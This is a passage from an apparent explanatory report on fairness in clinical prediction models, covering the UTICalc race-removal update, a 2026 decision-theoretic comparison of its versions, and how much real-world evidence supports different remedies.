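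UTICalc, a children's health tool, shows how far the two approaches can diverge. It estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, and doctors use it to decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. Its developers removed race in 2022 and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions using a decision tree, which assigns a value to each possible outcome and weights that value by the outcome's probability.

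The new version made true-positive rates more equal between Black children and other children. It changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, 27 of whom would now have a catheter, and for 43 of 180 other children, 35 of whom would now avoid one. But the average expected value for patients fell only slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

It is less clear whether the benefit became more equal. The racial gap in expected value fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which Anderson and colleagues report as not statistically significant (p = 0.44). But the change is about three times the standard deviation they give for it, which would normally suggest a real difference. They also based the values on the cost of care to insurers or patients, so the results may not reflect how families would weigh a painful procedure against a missed infection.

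### Which remedies hospitals have tried

Changes to the inputs of clinical formulas are the most fully implemented remedy. The race-free kidney equation and the waiting-time credits changed real transplant decisions, and researchers measured transplant rates afterwards. UTICalc's new version is also in use, but the comparison of its benefits relies on stored records and assumed values.

There is less evidence from working systems about changing labels. UC Davis Health and the Veterans Health Administration use labels other than cost, which shows that alternatives are practical. The 84% reduction came from the manufacturer's stored data, and no published study has followed patients before and after a health system replaced a cost label.

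The tests of recording-error models, group DRO and equal-opportunity constraints described here used stored data, simulations or mathematical proofs. Much of the evidence for group DRO comes from photographs of birds and celebrities, whose labels researchers can check by looking, whereas hospitals often have to test more patients to check their labels.
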